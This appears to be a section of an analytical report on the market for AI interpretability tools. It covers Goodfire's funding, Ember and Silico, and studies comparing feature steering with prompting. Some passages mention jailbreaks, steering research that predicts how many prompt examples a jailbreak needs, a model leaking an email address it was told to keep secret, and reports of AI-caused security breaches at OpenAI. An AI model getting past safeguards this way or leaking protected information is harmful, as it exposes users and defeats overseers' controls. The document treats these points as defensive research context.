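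Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that publishes surveys of companies buying AI, has invested in both Goodfire and Anthropic. It benefits if people believe that customers want what those two companies sell, though that doesn't make its figures wrong.

### Experiments that attach a cost

A survey that counts firms worried about explainability shows roughly how many value inspection at all. To learn whether that value (v in the condition for switching to a legible model) is large, researchers have to make people give something up in exchange for inspection.

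*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people who were not AI experts. Participants valued interpretability across many real applications, regardless of how accurate or autonomous the AI was. They thought it most important when stakes were high and resources were scarce, as when a system decides which patients get a transplant. But when interpretability reduced accuracy, they put accuracy first, including when stakes were high and resources were scarce.

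The switching condition may explain this apparent inconsistency. High stakes raise both v, the value of an explanation, and V, the value of a model that gets the answer right. If V rises faster, people can want interpretability more and still be less willing to accept errors to get it. This result is discouraging for sellers of legible models, because hospitals and banks are the customers they hope to win.

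Opinions also depend on the setting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* used citizens' juries, in which a small group of people hears evidence and deliberates before giving a view. Jurors favoured accuracy in health care, but in other fields they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more. Some argued that explanations help people learn and improve their future prospects, while others wanted humans to be able to find and correct bias. An applicant who wants to do better next time needs to know which facts about her counted against her, and a list of the features active inside the model would not help her much. Finding bias is a better argument for tools that inspect a model's internals, although auditors can also look for bias by comparing a system's decisions across groups.

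The closest thing to a price comes from König, Wurster and Siewert (2021), in *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*. They used a method called choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between versions of a product that differ in several ways at once. Nobody has to state how much an explanation is worth. The researchers infer it from the choices. In its simplest form, the method assigns each version a score

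U = βE − γP + other qualities

where E is 1 if the product explains itself and 0 if it doesn't, P is the price, and β and γ are weights that the researchers estimate. The higher a version's score, the more often people should choose it. The value of explainability in money is β/γ. If β were 0.3 and γ were 0.1 per euro a month, for example, an explanation would be worth €3 a month, and at any higher premium a typical respondent would prefer the opaque version.

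König and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 people in Germany about a personal AI assistant. Respondents hardly cared about energy efficiency. They valued explainability, but minor costs were enough to cancel that value. König and colleagues conclude that consumer demand is unlikely to bring about explainable AI and that regulation is needed. The paper's title and conclusion seem to conflict, but both are consistent with a small, positive willingness to pay.

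That result shouldn't be applied to companies. Someone choosing an assistant for her phone loses little if it can't explain a restaurant recommendation, whereas a bank whose model can't explain a decision may face a fine or a lawsuit. A bank's v and V could each be thousands of times larger.

All these experiments share the usual weakness of stated preferences: people choosing between imaginary products don't have to live with the result, and they may pick the answer that sounds responsible. Wording matters too, since a system described as right 95% of the time can seem more attractive than one described as wrong 5% of the time. Stated preferences are more reliable for comparisons, such as whether people care more about explanations in one setting than in another, and least reliable for the size of a budget. Participants also had to assume that explainability would reduce accuracy, and their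 answers can't show whether it does.

These experiments also didn't offer anyone access to a model's internals. "Explainable" meant that people could understand the system or its decisions, so a written reason might have been enough for them. A more useful experiment would recruit people who buy AI for banks or hospitals and offer them contracts for the same assistant. Every contract would include logs and filters. Some would add alarms from probes, others would add full access to activations, and price and error rate would vary. To give buyers a reason to choose truthfully, the organisers could pick one of each buyer's choices at random and supply it at the stated price. Because every contract would include logs and filters, the premium buyers accepted for access to activations would measure v(1 − s), the value of inspection that text-level tools don't already supply.

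## Where the money has gone

Until someone runs that experiment, the nearest substitute is a record of what companies have paid. The record is lopsided because startups tend to announce their funding but rarely disclose their sales. Most of the public information about interpretability companies concerns Goodfire.

### Goodfire's investors

Goodfire opened in June 2024 and raised a $7m seed round that August. Menlo Ventures led its $50m Series A in April 2025, and Anthropic also invested (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 the company raised another $150m at a valuation of $1.25 billion, bringing the total to about $207m. Mehta (2025), in *Goodfire*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, puts the April 2025 valuation at $200m, so the valuation rose more than sixfold in ten months.

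Anthropic's investment in Goodfire's second round shows a developer's interest in interpretability, but the sum was small. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), citing a report in the American press, says Anthropic put in $1m, or 2% of the round. That is about 0.03% of the $3.5 billion Anthropic had raised for itself a month earlier. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*, Anthropic planned to spend part of that $3.5 billion on its own interpretability research.

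None of this money measures what customers will pay. An investor buys a share of whatever the company may be worth one day. Suppose, for simplicity, that the company either succeeds or ends up worthless. Then

valuation = q × W

where q is the chance of success and W is what success would be worth in today's money. A valuation of $1.25 billion is consistent with a 50% chance of a company worth $2.5 billion. It is equally consistent with a 10% chance of one worth $12.5 billion, in which case the investors themselves expect to lose their money nine times out of ten. The company needs no customers on the day they invest. It may never need many, because a large AI developer could buy it for its research.

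Some investors do know the customers. Yan-David Erlich of B Capital, which led Goodfire's $150m round, was previously chief operating officer and chief revenue officer at Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking machine-learning experiments. In SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026; the headline amount is wrong, but the text gives the right one), he says he watched thousands of teams at that company who could monitor their models but couldn't understand why the models behaved as they did.

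Erlich's account is better informed than most investors' enthusiasm, although he was explaining an investment his firm had just made. It is evidence of a need, but not of a purchase. The teams he describes were using software that recorded what their models did. They may have wanted something deeper and found nothing on sale, or they may have decided that tracking was good enough.

### What Goodfire has charged for

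Goodfire's announcements don't include its revenue, number of customers or contract sizes. The best clue is the price list of Ember, a service it launched in December 2024. Ember ran two of Meta's open-weight Llama models on Goodfire's computers and let users search for features and steer with them. Mehta reports that in August 2025 Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger. It also limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute.

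These figures put a ceiling on what one ordinary customer could spend. An organisation that ran at the limit day and night for a year would use

50,000 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 26.3 billion tokens

and would pay about $50,000 on the larger model or $9,200 on the smaller. To earn $10m a year this way, Goodfire would have needed about 200 organisations using the larger model at full capacity without a break. Some customers may have negotiated higher limits, and partners may have paid separately for researchers' time. But the published price list was suited to experiments, not to a bank answering all its customers' messages.

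The known users were mostly experimenting. More than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's tools at a research hackathon in November 2024. Mehta writes that Ember's token use was nearly tripling each month as hundreds of researchers worked with it. A new service can triple its use for several months and still be small, and researchers trying a tool are not evidence that companies are building products on it.

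Goodfire then withdrew the service, or at least its public version. In a notice dated February 2026, at the top of *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Goodfire states that it has deprecated its SAE demo and API. That same month it announced its largest funding round and invited "a few select design partners" to work with it on custom models. It has since released Silico, for companies that train or fine-tune models themselves.

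Goodfire gave no reason in its notice. Demand may have been weak, or the service may have been too expensive to run. Mehta thinks the strict limits reflect how much computing the service needed, so it could have been popular and still lost money. In either case, Goodfire moved from many small buyers to a few large ones, which fits the earlier arithmetic on buyers with a pressing need.

In the post under that notice, from November 2024, Goodfire reported that teams preferred to adjust prompts quickly and move to newer models rather than put resources into fine-tuning. It took this as an argument for steering, which it says is as easy as trying a new prompt. But an SAE's features are specific to the model it was trained on. A customer who changes models every few months needs a new SAE each time, but can reuse most of a prompt with a few edits. Text-level tools will therefore be cheaper for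 these customers to maintain.

### Scientists as customers

Goodfire's announcements and Mehta's profile name eight partners besides OpenAI. The Japanese internet company Rakuten and two organizations that test AI systems, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, were early users of Ember. The Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic, Radical AI and Prima Mente work in science or medicine, and the eighth partner is Microsoft. None of the eight is a bank, and only Rakuten much resembles an ordinary business using AI to serve consumers, though Goodfire may also have confidential customers.

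"Partner" is also vague, since it can mean a paying customer, a research collaborator or a company that let Goodfire use its logo. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) more specifically calls Prima Mente, a healthcare startup, one of Goodfire's first customers, but doesn't report what Prima Mente paid.

Prima Mente had built a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. Goodfire's researchers examined the model and concluded that it relied mainly on the length of the fragments. According to SiliconANGLE, the scientific literature had no data on the diagnostic value of fragment length. If the finding holds up in further study, it could be valuable even to a laboratory that never uses the model.

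Prima Mente's demand was almost entirely for legibility. It wanted to learn something its model had picked up and people had not, rather than to stop the model from discussing a topic such as investments. Text-level tools are a poor substitute because the model can't produce a written explanation of its diagnoses. Researchers could vary the length of the fragments and watch the diagnosis change, but only if they already suspected that length mattered.

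Scientific customers can also check what they buy more easily than a bank can. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, worked with Goodfire on Evo 2, a model of DNA. Goodfire trained SAEs on one layer of the model and compared the resulting features with parts of the genome biologists had already mapped, such as the boundaries between protein-coding and non-coding stretches. Mehta reports that most of these features matched the known maps well. A bank has no comparable reference for "investment advice", so it has to trust the feature's label or build its own test.

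The evidence for scientific demand is still weak. Goodfire quotes an Arc co-founder who credits its tools with extracting new biological concepts from Evo 2, but a quotation in a partner's funding announcement is close to advertising. Scientific customers also have little reason to ask for a different architecture as long as Goodfire's tools work on the model they have.

### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

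The largest sum anyone has put on access to a model's internals is the more than $5 billion OpenAI considered paying for the startup Goodfire, in an acquisition that didn't happen. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported the talks in November 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's staff had been trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times.

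According to IT之家's fuller account of the same report, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial deal. OpenAI reportedly hoped Goodfire's technology would help it understand its models' behaviour better. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. The two sides never agreed on a sale.

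All this depends on unnamed sources in one publication. 第一财经's *OpenAI据悉曾考虑以超50亿美元收购初创公司Goodfire* (2026), a brief item from an established Chinese financial news outlet, repeats the $5 billion figure but attributes it to press reports and adds no independent confirmation. An exploratory proposal is much weaker evidence than a completed purchase, since OpenAI might have lowered the price after examining Goodfire's accounts.

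If the report is right, though, it is the best sign so far that a buyer with a serious problem will pay a lot to inspect a model's internals. OpenAI already had its models' transcripts and all the text-level tools it wanted to build, but it apparently thought Goodfire could add something worth billions.

It is less clear what the money would have bought. In a second article, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Cammarata argues that neural networks look opaque largely because researchers have used bad tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his test on GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools,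 he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning.

With a sample of 500, chance alone would probably move the 70% by no more than about four points. The more serious doubts are about the method. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, cautioned the paper's readers that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without any guarantee of a complete picture. It is also unclear whether the approach will work on frontier models, which have millions of neurons. If OpenAI was bidding partly for this research, the $5 billion was a bet on future discoveries, like the investors' money, and is weak evidence of what a working tool would sell for.

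An acquisition would also have given OpenAI a team of researchers with scarce expertise and let it decide whether rivals could keep using Goodfire's technology. Both would be valuable even if customers never asked to inspect a model's activations.

Goodfire chose to stay independent when OpenAI asked about buying it because its managers expected revenue from several AI developers. If investors eventually value Goodfire at ten times its yearly revenue, it would need $500m a year to be worth $5 billion, or $50m from each of ten developers. Few companies train models on a scale that could justify paying that much, and each of them could decide to do the work itself. OpenAI has already brought in Goodfire's researchers as outside assessors, which costs less than buying the company.

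### Smaller companies, free tools and research teams

The other interpretability startups with known funding have raised far less than Goodfire's $207m. Guide Labs, the maker of Steerling-8B, has raised a $9m seed round. Mehta lists Tilde, which raised $8m, and Wisent, which had raised between £250,000 and £500,000 by August 2025. Goodfire accounts for more than nine-tenths of the four companies' combined total of roughly $225m.

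Of these four companies, only Guide Labs is in business to build models that are readable from the start, and it has about 4% of the money. The split isn't exact, because Goodfire also spends on research into how to train models. Still, most of the money has gone to companies whose tools can work on models that others have built.

The smaller firms have also had to decide how much inspection to sell. Wisent reads activations to build guardrails, and customers can tune its filters on small sets of examples and deploy them in minutes. It gives up depth of understanding for speed. Tilde released a system for controlling models with SAEs a week before Ember appeared, but has since moved towards infrastructure that spreads the cost of training such tools. Reticular, another startup on Mehta's list, works only on models of proteins.

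Total spending on interpretability is certainly higher than $225m. That figure leaves out what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others spend on salaries and computing for their own research teams, which never appears as a purchase. Mehta lists these teams among the main risks to Goodfire, because the developers who most need interpretability can often build the tools themselves. Free software also reduces potential sales. The research group EleutherAI gives away interpretability tools, and Goodfire has published SAEs of its own. A bank's specialists could do a lot of work on an open-weight model while buying only computing time.

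### Money for text-level tools

Observability software records what an AI system receives, does and returns, so that engineers can find faults and keep an audit trail. LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, sells an observability product called LangSmith. TrustList's *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith* reports a funding round a third larger than the four interpretability startups' combined funding. One of the investors, DFJ Growth, has invested in both kinds of tool, as it also put money into Goodfire.

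LangChain's claim about use is more interesting than the funding. The company says that more than 7,000 organisations run, test or govern agents on LangSmith. This is the seller's own figure, and it doesn't separate paying customers from others. It also includes organisations that use LangSmith to run agents, some of which may care little about control. But even if only one organisation in ten pays for LangSmith to test or govern its agents, that would be 700 buyers.

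Transluce's Docent and Apollo Research's Watcher fall between a plain log and a probe. They inspect AI agents' transcripts so that people don't have to read all of them. They look for the kinds of behaviour that worry buyers of tools that inspect a model's internals, but they need only text. Apollo was among the first users of Ember, so it had a chance to see what features could offer. It may well use both methods, but a product that reads transcripts can serve customers who rent closed models.

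Established companies also acquire the makers of this kind of software. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, acquired Weights & Biases in March 2025. Much of the spending is hard to see because cloud providers sell filters alongside the models they host. A bank that uses AWS's topic filter, for example, pays for it on the same bill as its computing.

Analysts' estimates of the market are larger and less useful. Mehta cites one that puts the market for "explainable AI" at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030, which implies growth of 20% a year, and counts Goodfire as part of it. But most explanation methods used by UK financial firms rank a model's input variables and don't examine its activations. Even if an estimate that includes such software is right, it is almost no help in judging Goodfire's prospects. If tools for reading internals had even 1% of a $10 billion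 market, their sellers would take in $100m a year. At Ember's prices, that would have required about 2,000 organisations running at the limit.

The table compares the main sums. Developers' revenue would be the natural measure of demand, but without Goodfire's revenue there is nothing to compare it with. Anthropic's fundraising gives a rough idea of the developers' scale instead.

| What the sum measures | Date or stage | Amount | Reliability |
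|---|---|---|---|
| Funding of Goodfire, Guide Labs, Tilde and Wisent | All known rounds | About $225m | Good for Goodfire, which announced its own rounds; weaker for the others |
| Goodfire's valuation | February 2026 | $1.25 billion | Good as a record of what investors agreed to |
| OpenAI's reported proposal for Goodfire | Summer 2026 | Over $5 billion | Limited: unnamed sources, and no sale |
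| LangChain's funding | Series C round only | $300m at a $3 billion valuation | Fair: TrustList is a little-known site |
| Yearly "explainable AI" market | 2025 | About $10 billion | Poor: an analysts' estimate with a very broad definition |
| Anthropic's funding | March 2025, one round | $3.5 billion | Good, but it paid for much besides interpretability |

These amounts measure different things, so their ratios don't measure relative demand. LangChain is also only one company, and its valuation, like Goodfire's, includes investors' hopes. Customer numbers are more informative. LangChain claims thousands of organisations, while Goodfire names eight partners and is looking for a few more. Part of that gap is Goodfire's choice, since it picks customers who need a lot of its researchers' time. But a company that could sell the same tool to thousands of businesses would have a strong reason to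 do so, and Goodfire tried that with Ember before it closed the public service.

Most likely, ordinary businesses pay mainly to control and log a model's text inputs and outputs, while scientists and model developers pay to understand its internals. The scientists and developers have the model's weights and can directly use what they find inside. A bank that paid for access to activations, in addition to its existing filters and logs, would be good evidence against this view, but Goodfire has not yet named such a bank.

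## Feature steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Through its now withdrawn service Ember, Goodfire sold feature steering as a way to get behaviour that prompts could not produce. Studies that directly compare the two mostly favour prompts.

### How steering works

Steering starts with a direction, v, which is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations at one layer of the model. An SAE supplies thousands of directions at once, and the user looks for the one whose label fits. Difference-in-means is a cheaper method that needs no SAE. A researcher collects passages that contain the concept and passages that don't, averages the model's activations over each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. While the model runs, the software replaces the activations h with

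h′ = h + αv

and the later layers carry on from h′. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it.

Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose the layer in the bank's model has two. They average (4, 3) in conversations with investment advice and (1, −1) in the rest. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). When a customer asks about savings, the layer produces h = (3, 2), which has an advice score of 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. If the bank sets α to −3, then h′ = (1.2, −0.4) and the advice score falls to 0.4.

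Suppose the same model represents savings accounts along the direction u = (1, 0). The savings score was 3 before steering and is now 1.2, although the bank never meant to change it. The two directions overlap, so a push along v changes the savings score by

α(u · v) = −3 × 0.6 = −1.8

Stronger steering increases the side effect. The savings score falls from 3 to zero at α = −5, and to −3 at α = −10. At that point h′ is (−3, −6), which may be unlike anything the later layers processed during training. In a real model those layers don't respond in proportion, so developers have to measure the damage because they can't calculate it from the formula alone.

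The best-known example of steering is Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they turned it up, the model talked about the bridge. Anthropic let the public try this version for a short time in May 2024. It showed that adjusting a feature can change what a model writes, but a customer can also get a chatbot to talk about a bridge with a prompt.

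### Prompting and steering on 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared the methods on 500 concepts using two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to work a given concept into the model's answers to ten ordinary instructions. Another language model then scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three questions: whether the concept was there (c), whether the answer followed the instruction (i) and whether it read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

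3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which punishes a method that does badly on any one of them. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero anywhere gives zero. Golden Gate Claude would do poorly on this measure whenever it brought up the bridge instead of answering the question.

For the prompting method, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept and the researchers placed it before the instruction. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths on half the instructions, kept the best one and scored it on the other half. This gave the steering methods some tuning that the prompts did not get.

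The table shows results averaged over the two layers tested in each model. Detection is the chance that a method scores a random passage containing the concept higher than a random passage without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection, both models | Steering, 2B model (0–2) | Steering, 9B model (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | Not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |
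| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | Not tested | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting beat SAE steering on about 95% of concepts, counting ties as half. It also beat ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own steering method, although having invented it gave them some reason to want steering to do well.

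Probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for changing the model's behaviour. Using labelled examples made SAE features much better at detecting concepts but no better at steering. Companies that sell access to a model's internals therefore can't assume that a method that detects concepts well will also steer the model well, and buyers have to test for the two separately. Choosing SAE features by their effect on the output, instead of by how well they detect a concept, might have improved steering.

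Cost isn't a reason to prefer SAEs either. The data for each concept consisted of 144 generated examples at less than $0.00006 apiece, for a total of under a cent. A bank that knows which subject it wants to control can get a direction from a few such examples. It needs a large dictionary of features only if it doesn't know what it is looking for.

The test put steering at a disadvantage in some ways. The concepts came from automatic labels for SAE features, which Wu and colleagues describe as often shallow. The SAEs for the smaller model had also been trained on a version that had not yet learned to follow instructions. More importantly, the test involved adding a concept to an answer, which prompts do well, while banks often want to keep a subject out. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which SAEs gave the best results at stopping a model from writing regular expressions,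 a kind of search pattern used in code. That is closer to the bank's problem, but a regular expression is a much simpler concept than investment advice.

These models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. But the gap would have to narrow a lot to change the result, and nothing in the table suggests that it will. Prompting improved by half between the smaller model and the larger one, while SAE steering and difference-in-means barely changed. Two models from one family don't establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, prompting will become a stronger competitor as models improve, leaving less unmet demand for steering.

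### Side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined side effects more closely and used a commercial model. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and steered each one at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed little. Outside that range they fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The researchers were surprised that the safe range was the same for all 29 features. A company selling access to these features could therefore set the same limit for all of them.

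Within the safe range, some features did what their labels suggested. Moving "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, whereas the feature for immigration itself changed them by only 4%. Turning up "Gender bias awareness", however, increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.

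The effects of steering are hard to predict partly because a feature's label describes when the feature is active, not what it does. To learn the effects, Anthropic ran every evaluation on all 29 features. It found a useful one, "Multiple perspectives and balance", which cut the age bias score by 17% at a strength of 5 without reducing accuracy on the bias test. A customer would have to run similar tests before using a feature in a public product, and again after changing models.

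In a small test on questions about immigration and abortion, Anthropic found that prompts were about as effective as steering and had similar side effects. This result is more favorable to steering than AxBench's, but doing no better than prompts is still a problem for a company that wants to charge for steering. The finding is tentative because the study covered only 29 features out of millions and used multiple-choice questions with only ten samples each.

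Steering also has drawbacks in a task that companies care about. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used steering to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests. The steered model also refused more safe requests and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. Excessive refusal can't explain the lower scores, because the model didn't refuse any of the test questions. In the condition for switching to a legible model, this kind of loss counts toward c, the capability a buyer gives up, although here the buyer would lose it without changing models.

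### Whether SAEs find the right concepts

Some of the poor results may come from SAEs rather than steering. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, reported a practical test of SAEs as detectors of requests with a harmful purpose, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on jailbreaks that were missing from the training examples, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

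A plain probe trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, probably because the SAE had lost information the task needed.

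The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs for exploratory debugging, because they had exposed accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples. Even that advantage may be small. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for accidental patterns and bad data. Two researchers worked on both projects, so the findings are not fully independent.

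Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. The share could be higher or lower in a language model, but if it is anywhere near that low, a bank that searches an SAE for "investment advice" may find no suitable feature, or one that covers only part of the concept.

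A direction made by difference-in-means doesn't have this problem, and some newer work on bias has used directions that don't come from SAEs. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) trained a steering vector on 300 examples for each of eight kinds of bias, chose the steering strength using separate data, and found that the method was effective and took little compute. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues for steering on the grounds that prompts against bias give unstable results when reworded, while fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and can make a model forget other things.

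Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, reduced gender bias with a method that uses projection. In its simplest form, projection removes however much of a concept is present in each activation, instead of adding the same vector every time. In the bank's example, it would subtract 3.4 times v, which would reduce the advice score to zero, and it would not change a message whose advice score was already zero. Because v overlaps with savings, the savings score would still fall from 3 to 0.96.

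These results are compatible with AxBench, because reducing one known bias is easier than handling 500 assorted concepts. They make a reasonable case for steering as a specialised tool, but a weaker case for selling it as a general control for any concept a customer can name.

Goodfire had reached a similar view of its own product by February 2026, when its head of product, Myra Deng, was interviewed on the Latent Space podcast (*The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*). She said that Goodfire had tried steering with its first API and found that it still fell short of prompting and fine-tuning. Her account is good evidence because a company that had just raised $150m had a strong incentive to say the opposite.

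Her colleague Mark Bissell described research that suggests a more basic reason why steering competes with prompting. It found that steering a model and putting examples in its prompt have such closely related effects that steering experiments can predict how many examples a jailbreak will need. One of the hosts objected that steering usually changes only a few layers, so it cannot be exactly equivalent to prompting. But if the relation holds even roughly, a buyer who already has prompts has little reason to pay for steering unless it is cheaper or more convenient.

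### What a dial might do better

Goodfire originally expected customers to write a prompt first and to try steering when they could no longer improve the prompt. Its argument therefore did not depend on steering outperforming a good prompt at tasks that prompts handle well. In a November 2024 post, Goodfire claimed that steering suits fine adjustments, combinations of several settings, and behaviour that should change only under certain conditions.

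The simplest argument for feature steering is that it allows fine adjustment. Goodfire published a chart in which the average length of a model's answers changed with the strength of a conciseness feature. A user can write a prompt asking for a short answer, or for fifty words, but there is no obvious way to ask for one that is "a fifth more technical". AxBench doesn't test fine adjustment, because it keeps only the best steering strength for each concept. However, fine adjustment is useful only if a company cares about the difference between one setting and the next, and a few well-written prompts may give it all the settings it needs.

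Combinations are harder than the idea of a row of dials suggests. Goodfire imagines a company with ten customer segments, each of which needs its own mix of conciseness and technical detail, and proposes adjusting the features for each user instead of maintaining ten prompts. But dials whose directions overlap interfere with each other. In the bank's example, suppose the assistant should give less advice but say as much as before about savings. Turning savings back up by 1.8 restores that score, but it also raises the advice score by 1.8 × 0.6, or about 1.1. To lower advice by 3 and leave savings alone, the bank needs strengths a for advice and b for savings such that

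a + 0.6b = −3 and 0.6a + b = 0

The answer is a ≈ −4.7 and b ≈ 2.8. This is easy with two dials, but the bank has to know about the savings problem before it can correct it, and a real model may have many thousands of concepts that overlap with the one the bank wants to change.

Conditional steering could avoid much of the damage because it leaves the model unchanged most of the time. In its launch post for Ember, Goodfire described software that detects the pattern of a jailbreak and only then turns up the model's refusal feature. Goodfire claims this made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks without affecting its performance, speed or cost. The experiment on Phi-3 Mini gives reason to seek independent confirmation, but a good detector might well prevent most of the unnecessary refusals. A bank could also skip the steering and have ordinary software return a fixed message once a detector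 has identified a jailbreak.

Steering may also persist where an instruction fails. AI Engineer, which organises conferences for software developers, describes a live demonstration in 2025 in which Bissell gave a Llama model his email address and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then gave it to him as soon as he asked. With Ember he could select a word in the output, see which features had been active at that point, and change them. The demonstration covered only one failure, so a buyer can't judge from it how often the repair would hold. Fine-tuning also persists from one conversation to the next, and it outperformed steering in AxBench.

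Steering probably has its best chance with models whose output is hard to control in words. In May 2025 Goodfire released Paint With Ember, an experimental tool that lets people make and edit images by changing an image model's activations. Painting a concept onto part of an image may be easier than describing the change in a prompt. Deng told Latent Space that Goodfire was looking for partners working on video and robotics, where there is no clean way to give instructions in language. She also said that concepts in images are easy to check because a person can look at them. But this market consists of people who build or edit visual media, and doesn't include companies that need a text assistant to answer questions about bank accounts.

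Better methods may yet improve steering for text. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, covers the company's research on concepts that a model arranges in curved shapes instead of along straight lines. If a model arranges the months in a ring, for example, a straight push from January towards July passes through the middle of the ring, where there is no month. A push that follows the curve might cause less damage. Models trained to use named concepts, such as Steerling-8B, might also avoid the need to find directions after training.

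### From Ember to Silico

Finding good features in a large model was difficult, so Goodfire gave Ember a mode called Auto Steer, which chose the features and their strengths based on a short written request. This made the product easier to use and let customers control the model by typing what they wanted, much as they would with a prompt.

In April 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A* still presented Ember as the company's flagship. By May 2026, Ember was gone, and the company's home page promoted Silico, its tool for model developers. Rakuten, one of Ember's first users, now uses Goodfire's technology daily, but to detect private information in messages rather than to steer models.

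Goodfire introduced Silico in April 2026. According to the company, Silico checks the internal health of a customer's model, helps find the causes of the model's failures, and includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the model. The product page has an access request form but no price, and its text names no customers. Goodfire's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, mentions work with a robotics team but doesn't name the team.

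Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, says that companies pay $1,000 a month for each user, and that special prices and grants for safety researchers will follow. He says a project staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost seven figures.

A Silico seat costs $12,000 a year. A team of five would pay $60,000, which is more than the $50,000 or so that an ordinary Ember customer could have spent. Goodfire would need about 83 seats to match one $1m project. The company now charges for the time of people who build models, whereas Ember charged for the text a model processed. If use of a bank's assistant grows tenfold, Silico's revenue from that bank doesn't change unless the bank hires more people to work on the model.

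The simplest explanation for the change is that steering didn't work well enough, and Deng's account supports it. She also said it was unclear what the product would be, although she thought the ability to adapt a model quickly was obviously valuable. Customers may accept that uncertainty for a month's worth of free experiments, but they are less likely to accept it for a yearly contract. In a demonstration on the same podcast, Bissell steered Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, while it looked for a bug in some code. It began writing in teenage slang and could still use its software tools. This impressive engineering makes it less likely that the size of modern models was the main obstacle. But the hosts could not say what a business would use it for, and Deng said Goodfire didn't want steering to be useful only for style.

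Goodfire may have moved away from steering because customers wanted help with their own models. Deng said that many people had told the company they wanted to fine-tune open-weight models for their products but found it hard to get the behaviour they wanted. Healthcare organisations with their own models had approached Goodfire when it was about three months old. These customers had a problem that a better prompt could not solve, and they already had the access to activations that Goodfire's methods require. They may also have been willing to pay far more than Ember's users.

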